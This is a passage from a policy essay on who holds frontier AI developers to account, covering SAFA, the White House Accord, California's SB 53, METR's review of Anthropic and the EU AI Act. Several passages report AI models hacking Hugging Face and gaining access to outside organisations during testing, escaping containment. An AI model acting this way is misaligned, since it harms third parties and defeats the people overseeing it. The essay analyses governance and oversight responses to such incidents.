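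The compromise also did not restrict research at first. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) explains that nobody in 1990 could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. The limit now does restrict research. In a public dialogue that Sciencewise helped to commission, around 100 people met over six sessions in February and March 2026 to discuss the rule. Most wanted to keep a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where it should be.

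### Why the same science led to different laws

Other countries had access to the same embryology and made different choices. Germany passed a law in 1990 that banned research on embryos. Since 1996, the US Congress has refused to fund research that destroys embryos, but it has left privately funded work largely unrestricted.

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, compared the three countries' biotechnology policies. She argues that each country has its own "civic epistemology", the ways its citizens expect experts to show that a claim deserves belief. Americans tend to expect rival experts to argue in public, often in court, and to trust numbers. The British have tended to trust people with a record of public service, such as Warnock. Germans rely more on committees that represent the main groups in society.

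These are broad generalisations about three countries that also differed in other ways. German politicians, for example, had to consider the memory of Nazi medical experiments. BSE showed how quickly the British kind of trust can collapse. But Jasanoff's comparison is a useful warning against copying institutions from one country to another. An American Warnock committee might do equally careful work, but its chair's standing might matter to few people on the losing side.

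### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases are famous because something went wrong or people fought about them. Specialists also set standards for lifts, electrical wiring and thousands of other things with little dispute, so a list of controversies makes expert rule look worse than it is. The cases are better evidence of how expert rule fails than of how often. Experts got into the most trouble when they hid their doubts or had a second duty that conflicted with safety. An AI agency told both to win a race against China and to judge whether models are safe would have a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

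The biggest difference is that private companies lead the development of AI. The NIH could enforce its guidelines on research it funded, but it could only ask companies to follow them. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, started in 1976, so the scientists who stopped work in 1974 had careers at stake but very little money. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months, but none of the leading companies did.

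The Cambridge council could halt experiments because they were going to happen in Cambridge, but a city that banned a frontier model would still be exposed to the effects of its use elsewhere. Parliament took eight years to get from the Warnock committee to a law, which would be far too slow for frontier AI.

GM crops are the closest match to AI, since companies developed both. The British public had little influence through the official debate but a good deal as shoppers, who could make a product unprofitable by refusing to buy it. Supermarkets had stopped selling GM tomato paste years before the debate. Boycotts work less well for frontier AI, since people can't avoid its risks by refusing to buy it.

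## Who would answer to the public under American proposals for frontier AI

Americans depend on whoever tests and controls frontier models, since boycotts would give them little protection. By October 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, though a few states had. The White House had a one-page agreement with the biggest companies, and people inside those companies had proposed several new arrangements. Most of these plans rely on expert testing, but they give the public very different amounts of power over the experts.

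### Compulsory testing, as in aviation

In 2026 Dario Amodei called for the government to require developers to safety-test frontier models, much as aircraft makers must test new aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei and his main rivals, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, all favoured pre-release testing by outside bodies that could certify models and limit access to the most dangerous ones.

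Aviation has a public regulator that answers to voters through the president and Congress. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and must certify each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. The president nominates the head of the agency, the Senate confirms the choice, and Congress controls the agency's powers and budget. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes, so the FAA is not the only judge of its own mistakes.

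Even so, the FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. Boeing's staff did a large part of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information from the agency, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating this work. This accountability came only after two crashes. An AI regulator that was short of experts would probably rely on developers' staff in the same way, and it might not get the chance to correct its rules after a failure.

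### Employees who want the option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research, in case that became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing to a less cautious rival, so the companies would need someone neutral to hold them all to the same rules and check compliance.

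Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a count that put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's. The count took its staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories didn't specify who would decide when to slow down, or on what evidence. But Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes. He said these are impossible if the public and policymakers don't know what the companies are doing, so he wanted companies to disclose more about the models they were training and using internally. Such disclosure would help legislators even if they never ordered a slowdown.

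### Hassabis's standards body

Two weeks before the statement, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, had set out a plan for a new American standards body. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whichever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed. All other models are exempt.
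2. At first, developers voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. It works with federal agencies and national laboratories on the tests that concern national security. Developers help to design the early tests, but the body later writes secret ones so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
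4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the industry, because skilled testers and large amounts of computing are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He doesn't mention seats for workers, consumers or elected officials. He writes that questions about values and the future economy "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but treats them as separate from the technical work. The body couldn't keep them separate, because it would have to decide how dangerous a model must be to fail, and slowing the whole industry would affect patients waiting for new drugs and people worried about their jobs.

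Under this plan, most of the public's influence would have to come through federal oversight. Hassabis suggested modeling that oversight on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

### How FINRA answers to the government

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It isn't a government agency, but it can inspect brokers, fine them and bar them from the industry. It can do this because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't simply leave and carry on trading.

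The same body of law, which dates from 1938, puts a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), above FINRA. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and approves or rejects most of them. A broker whom FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC. The SEC can also inspect FINRA, change its rules, remove its directors or withdraw its registration. The president appoints the SEC's commissioners with the Senate's consent, and Congress can question them. FINRA's directors therefore answer indirectly to politicians whom voters can replace.

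This supervision also has a constitutional purpose, because American courts are wary of private bodies that use government power without review. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the decision.

A public supervisor can still supervise badly. Bernard Madoff, O'Neill's example of someone people should have trusted less, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Both FINRA and the SEC missed his fraud, even though the SEC had received detailed warnings. But afterwards the SEC's inspector general investigated the failure, and Congress questioned the officials responsible.

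In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a similar plan for AI, with the SEC as supervisor. Federal energy regulators supervise the body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, so Fortune (2026) overstates when it calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations. The SEC's power over FINRA comes from securities law, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to give any agency the same power over a body that regulates AI developers.

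### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to set up a standards authority for frontier AI without a supervisor. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies hoped to launch the authority, known as SAFA, by early 2027.

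李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail. The order ran into trouble after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit independent auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the government's small testing centre. They didn't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers.

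Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI evaluation group METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers, though the planners hadn't yet approached everyone on it. Such people would bring experience and credibility, but the companies would choose them and presumably could replace them.

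SAFA would copy FINRA's funding but not the two legal requirements that make FINRA a regulator. No law would require a developer to join, so a company that failed a test could leave, and no public agency would review what SAFA did. Suppose SAFA cleared a model after one of its main funders had pressed for a weaker test. A member of the public who found out could complain to the newspapers, but no official would be responsible for reopening the decision. A small developer that thought SAFA's standards were designed to exclude it might have to bring an antitrust case, which could take years.

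Mackenzie Austin (2026) makes the same comparison in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, arguing that self-regulation works for FINRA only because of the SEC, and that congressional gridlock makes a similar backstop for SAFA unlikely. She also quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman may be right, since no new technology brings benefits without risk. But he is weighing gains and losses that fall on other people, and, as Austin points out, nobody elected him to do that. A standards body controlled only by his company and its rivals would be making the same judgement on the public's behalf.

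Some competitors are suspicious too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of the Canadian company Cohere accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. As a competitor, he has a commercial reason to object. He also said that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them.

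### Lessons from the 2008 financial crisis

A second financial precedent, after FINRA's record, is the history of financial crises. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, used it to criticise self-regulation of AI in a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank.

The SEC's record before the 2008 crisis supports that criticism. From 2004 the agency supervised the five biggest independent investment banks through a voluntary programme. Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, then closed the programme and said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the banks' freedom to opt out had weakened the SEC's authority from the start.

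Several banks under compulsory supervision also failed or needed rescuing that year, so a legal duty to cooperate was not enough. But the SEC's programme at least had a government agency in charge, whereas SAFA would be voluntary and private.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies, who signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

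Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the pact but told reporters it was only "a start". Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact lets the companies decide how much oversight they need and what it should cover. Wheeler led the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, under President Obama.

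His objection gained new support on the day of the signing. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator might have taken those warnings more seriously, but under the accord the company chooses the evaluator and decides what to do with the findings.

The government has power over these companies, but Austin thinks it is using it badly. Before the meeting, Trump had threatened them with the government's criminal and regulatory powers if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories over possible harms to consumers. A few days later, Trump appointed Ferguson to a task force that manages the government's relations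 with the same companies.

The accord also seems to allow the companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, which they had feared might break antitrust law. Austin calls this something like "a soft antitrust waiver", but the administration could withdraw it if the companies agreed on something it disliked, such as slowing down. A promise not to enforce a law is much less reliable than an exemption passed by Congress.

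One could call this democratic control, since voters elected Trump, he wants faster development, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* he can dismiss Ferguson at will. The companies do answer to at least one elected official, but he isn't holding them to a published standard that anyone could check, and he has threatened to punish caution. Executives could reasonably conclude that releasing a doubtful model was safer than being seen to delay one.

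### State laws and the threat of pre-emption

The state laws are weaker than many people assume, but elected legislators passed them and the companies can't opt out. Most of California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. California's elected attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

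New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It is similar to California's SB 53, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The bill legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban.

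Under both laws, companies still write the detailed standards they have to meet, and no state official can stop a release in advance. The fines are also small. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion from investors in September, which is 30,000 times a $1 million penalty.

SB 53's definition of a critical incident also leaves a gap. It covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but otherwise a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advise California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. They see the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later ones, which is a sensible defence of a modest law as long as legislators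 revisit it.

Only California's voters could remove legislators who failed to act, though people in Texas or Kenya may face the same risks from a Californian company's model.

Congress could give all American voters a say by passing a national law, but it could also override state laws and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and in November 2026 Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to carry out SB 53. By then New York and Illinois had adopted similar laws.

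Pre-emption wouldn't necessarily reduce accountability. If Congress replaced the state laws with compulsory testing under a national regulator, the companies would face a stronger body that answered to more people. Replacing those laws with the accord, however, would leave the companies free to change their own rules.

### The answers to the five questions

The table applies the opening section's five questions to each proposal. The answers for Amodei's plan assume that Congress would set up an agency like the FAA, and those for SAFA are based on reported plans, which the companies could still change.

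| Proposal | Who writes the standard? | Who pays? | Who sees the evidence? | Who can stop a release? | Who can remove the deciders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's compulsory testing | A federal regulator | The government and developers | The regulator, and Congress if it asks | The regulator | The president, with Congress able to change the law |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though governments would have a role | Not specified |
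| Hassabis's standards body | Its board and staff, with developers' help at first | Mostly the industry | The body, and federal agencies for national security tests | Developers at first, later the body | Not specified, but a federal supervisor might |
| SAFA | People chosen by the founding companies | The companies | Undecided | The developer | Probably the founding companies |
| White House Accord | Each company | Each company | The company's board and its chosen evaluators | The developer | The company's board and owners |
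| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Each company, within duties set by legislators | Companies pay for their own tests | The public sees edited reports, and officials see incident reports | The developer | Voters can replace state officials but not executives |

The table leaves out export controls, which Nolan notes the Trump administration used against Fable 5 in June. These controls let an elected president stop some releases, but without the published tests or right of appeal that a good regulator would provide.

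### Whether a voluntary body is a good start

Supporters of SAFA can fairly ask what else would work in 2027, since Congress might spend years on a law while the companies release stronger models. Within months, a voluntary body could agree on a common test, share warnings about incidents and train auditors. Congress could later make the standards compulsory without having to write its own. Hassabis proposed this sequence, with voluntary testing first and a legal requirement once the tests had been shown to work.

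Something like this happened with the American electricity grid. For decades an industry body wrote voluntary reliability standards for power companies. In August 2003 a blackout cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards. In 2005 Congress gave federal regulators the authority to make such standards compulsory. The industry body's work was useful because the law could build on existing standards and expertise, but Congress acted only after the blackout.

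A voluntary body can also make a law less likely if politicians treat the problem as solved. Sacks's reaction to the accord suggests this could happen, although Congress was already making little progress before the accord. The companies could reduce the risk by publishing a date after which they would support making SAFA's tests compulsory under a federal agency. They could also give independent researchers a right to see the results, which wouldn't need a law.

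Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy suggest a more basic change to the design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. They were writing in July 2026, when federal supervision still seemed likely, and they thought a body like FINRA under the SEC could work. But they would split its work into three parts with separate funding:

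- Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for these.
- Infrastructure, meaning the shared tools for running tests. The companies could pay for this through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation, which applies the specifications to particular models.

Their reason is the credit-rating agencies' record before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed. FINRA addresses this kind of conflict by having more public governors than industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues say critics still worry that the public governors' own interests can shift until they pay less attention to the public's interests.

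Separate funding would make it harder for a company to buy a lenient standard. It wouldn't ensure that the public had any say in the standard, because "neutral" money could come from a private foundation whose staff nobody elected. Money from Congress would give the public more say, though legislators could then use the budget to pressure the experts.

Nguyen and colleagues also identify problems that money can't fix. Companies now let outsiders test their models under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time, and can refuse. Unless the law guaranteed access, even a well-funded independent body could test only what the companies let it see. Its findings might be useful to hostile states, and its access to every leading model would make it an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues add that the public wouldn't trust a body that tested only for the dangers that companies and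 security agencies fear, while nobody examined AI's effects on jobs, privacy and inequality.

That last problem is partly one of scope. A laboratory that tests models for cyberattack risks can't say much about unemployment, and it shouldn't have to. But if it is the only body with power over the companies, no one with that power is responsible for the public's other concerns.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

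Independent evaluation is already under way. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive findings from what the team published.

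METR was already investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems increasingly build their own successors, outsiders may have much less time to test each one or pass laws about it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation for eleven weeks. METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models free for the work.

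METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the increase, perhaps 80 per cent.

Readers can check part of the reasoning. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Readers who had only the benchmark figures couldn't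 rule out a fairly small acceleration.

METR had better evidence, but the public can't see most of it. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a plausible safety reason, since faster rivals would make a race more dangerous, but a company would also want to protect such information for commercial reasons. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

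The investigation also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its best estimate there was just under two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

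Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out an important doubt, much as British ministers did when they said beef was safe. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the omission if an evaluator hadn't read both versions.

The difference mattered because a roughly twofold speed-up was close to a warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold and also decided whether its models had crossed it. METR could disagree in public but couldn't overrule the company.

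METR also depends on the companies for access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and worked with it on risk assessments. Its criticism of Anthropic suggests that this dependence hasn't made it timid. Still, a company that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back, and the public couldn't make the company reconsider. The public also couldn't replace METR's staff if they did the job badly.

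Congress could do more with METR's work than METR can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could read the removed evidence in private, ask METR's staff which parts had persuaded them, and question Amodei under oath about the two versions of the August report. Committees already have these powers, so they wouldn't have to wait for a new law or for SAFA.

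## Who answers to the public under the EU AI Act and international proposals

Congress would have to subpoena Anthropic to see the evidence that the company removed from METR's report. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a standing power to demand such evidence since 2 August 2026. It can order developers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents and give it access to their models for testing, and fine them if they break the rules. These powers come from the AI Act, which elected politicians passed. But specialists and companies have worked out most of what the Act requires in practice, including how developers must assess the "systemic risk" of the most powerful models.

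### What elected politicians decided

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law, but the European Parliament and the Council have to agree to it. Voters directly elect the members of Parliament, and ministers from the 27 national governments vote in the Council. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

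That chapter requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Systemic risks, roughly, arise from a model's most advanced abilities and could do widespread harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change this number, but either Parliament or the Council can block it from doing so.

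Elected politicians therefore decided that developers must deal with these risks, and roughly which developers this duty covers. They left open which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept.

### The code of practice

The Act gave the job of organising a code of practice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, about 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part, and the experts published the result in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to a procedure:

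1. It identifies the systemic risks its model might create. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
3. It compares the results with levels of risk that it has defined in advance, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
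4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report explaining all this by the time it releases the model.

Parliament's broad duty still leaves the developer to decide what level of risk to other people is acceptable, though a public authority now reads the developer's reasons and can reject them.

Some MEPs noticed that the drafters were making policy. In March 2025, several who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the code made it optional for companies to assess some risks, such as discrimination, that the MEPs thought the law covered. Under the final code, companies are to consider fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the four listed risks are the only ones they must assess in every case. The MEPs had no vote on the text.

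Companies can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025. They must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do.

### Technical standards and the delay to the high-risk rules

The EU relies on private standards bodies to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets public benefits. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the part of the law it covers. A committee that decides what counts as adequate human oversight is therefore doing some of the legislature's work.

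Most people on the standards committees work for companies or are technical specialists, because taking part requires expertise and a lot of paid time. EU law gives consumer groups and trade unions a place in the discussions, but the national standards bodies vote.

The committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. By then the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models, so developers of those models can rely only on the code, which doesn't bring the same legal presumption.

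Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were missing. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply six days later. The rules for uses such as hiring and benefits now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028.

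Parliament and the Council voted for the delay, so voters can hold them responsible for it. They had an alternative, because the Act lets the Commission write technical specifications itself when standards are late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises them for a different reason. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the EU postponed them instead of fixing them.

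Legislators used the same law to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. This took them only a few months, so they can still decide quickly whether to allow a use of AI at all.

### The AI Office and its advisers

A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office. The European Commission chose them for two-year terms, with no more than three from any country, and most are academics. If a majority of the panel thinks a model poses a serious risk, it can issue an alert. This allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request changes (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act (Stieffatre, *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*), so the experts advise rather than rule.

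The AI safety field is small, and four panel members, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, also helped to lead the drafting of the code. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for leading developers. Members publish declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least look for conflicts.

A separate Advisory Forum has 174 members from universities, campaign groups and industry (Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* describes a complaint by 35 organisations and researchers that the Commission still hadn't set up the forum seven months after applications closed, although it was civil society's only formal channel. The Commission appointed both bodies in June 2026.

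The table shows who can challenge each part of this system.

| Stage | Who takes part | Who can object | Who can overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | The Commission proposes, Parliament and the Council decide | Voters, through MEPs and national governments | Parliament and the Council, if the Commission proposes a change, or the EU's courts |
| Technical standards | Company staff, other specialists and national standards bodies | National governments and Parliament | The Commission, which can withdraw recognition |
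| Code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Anyone who takes part in drafting | The Commission, which can replace an inadequate code with its own rules |
| A developer's risk assessment | The developer and any outside testers | The AI Office and the scientific panel | The Commission, which can require changes or withdraw the model |
| A Commission decision or fine | The AI Office, with the panel's advice | The developer | The EU's courts |

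Ordinary people have the most influence over the Act itself and very little over how a developer assesses its model. A business that builds products on a general-purpose model has an explicit right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. An individual can complain to a national authority, but those authorities mostly supervise particular uses of AI.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

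The Commission can now fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also restrict a dangerous model or take it off the European market, but it doesn't approve models before release.

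Its first test came from the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model escaped containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

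On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish a company for what happened during a test. But the duty to assess systemic risk covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its use, and Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If judges rule that the exemption applies, the Act won't cover the stage at which these models did their damage. Parliament couldn't change that unless the Commission first proposed an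 amendment.

Another worry is whether the EU has enough staff to enforce the Act. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's investigation of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, so the unit could in theory run about 14 such investigations at once. But it also has to cover other risks and support legal cases against some of the richest companies in the world.

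In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports German MEP Axel Voss's complaint that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The AI Office's staff answer to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. MEPs can question her but can't dismiss her individually. They can remove the whole Commission with a two-thirds majority, but this penalty is so severe that they are unlikely to use it over slow AI enforcement.

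### Alrawi and Unver on Europe's reliance on experts

In a 2025 essay for Internet Policy Review, Ahmed Alrawi calls the way the EU made the AI Act a "technocratic drift". He argues that industry groups such as DigitalEurope shaped the Act's language, while the people most exposed to bad AI systems had little say. He begins with Franciska Manuputty, a single mother whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and told to repay €30,000. She came to rely on food banks and faced eviction. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority's system had illegally used people's nationality.

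Her case is strong evidence for Dewey's point about the pinching shoe, but weaker evidence against government by unelected experts, because elected Dutch politicians had passed the harsh repayment rules. The country's highest administrative court upheld those rules until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed legislators, ministers and judges as well as the tax authority.

Alrawi also says that the EU's consultations were largely inaccessible to ordinary citizens. They were open to anyone, but only 406 of the 1,215 replies to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI policy came from individual citizens. This supports his broader point, since lobbyists, unlike most citizens, are paid to reply.

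He proposes that member states hold accessible local forums before they adopt plans for AI, that an independent observatory study AI's effects through fieldwork, and that policymakers ask whether a system has broad social consent as well as whether it is technically safe. The observatory is the most practical idea, because researchers who visited families like Manuputty's could have reported the problem years earlier. Social consent is a riskier test, because a popular programme can still be cruel to a minority. Many Dutch voters wanted the government to be tough on benefit fraud.

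The legal scholar Mehmet Bilal Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, looks more closely at the Act's machinery. He judges three of its tools by how well they allow participation, open debate and accountability:

- Technical standards, where money and expertise determine who takes part and the committees discuss what is feasible more than what is fair.
- Voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk AI, which companies can interpret as they like and nobody enforces.
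- Regulatory sandboxes, in which selected companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision, usually without the people those systems will affect.

Unver concludes that the Act does more to make AI safe and reliable than to give people a say in what "safe" or "fair" should mean. He wants standards committees to reserve places for public-interest representatives, keep open records of their debates and assess the value judgements in each standard. Consumer groups can already attend but are outnumbered, so reserved places would help only if they came with votes and money. Open records would cost little and would let MEPs see, before a standard took effect, which political choices the committee had made.

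His criticism of codes of conduct doesn't fully apply to the code of practice for general-purpose models. A company can decline to sign the code, but the Commission can still fine it for ignoring the underlying duty.

### What Parliament and the courts can do

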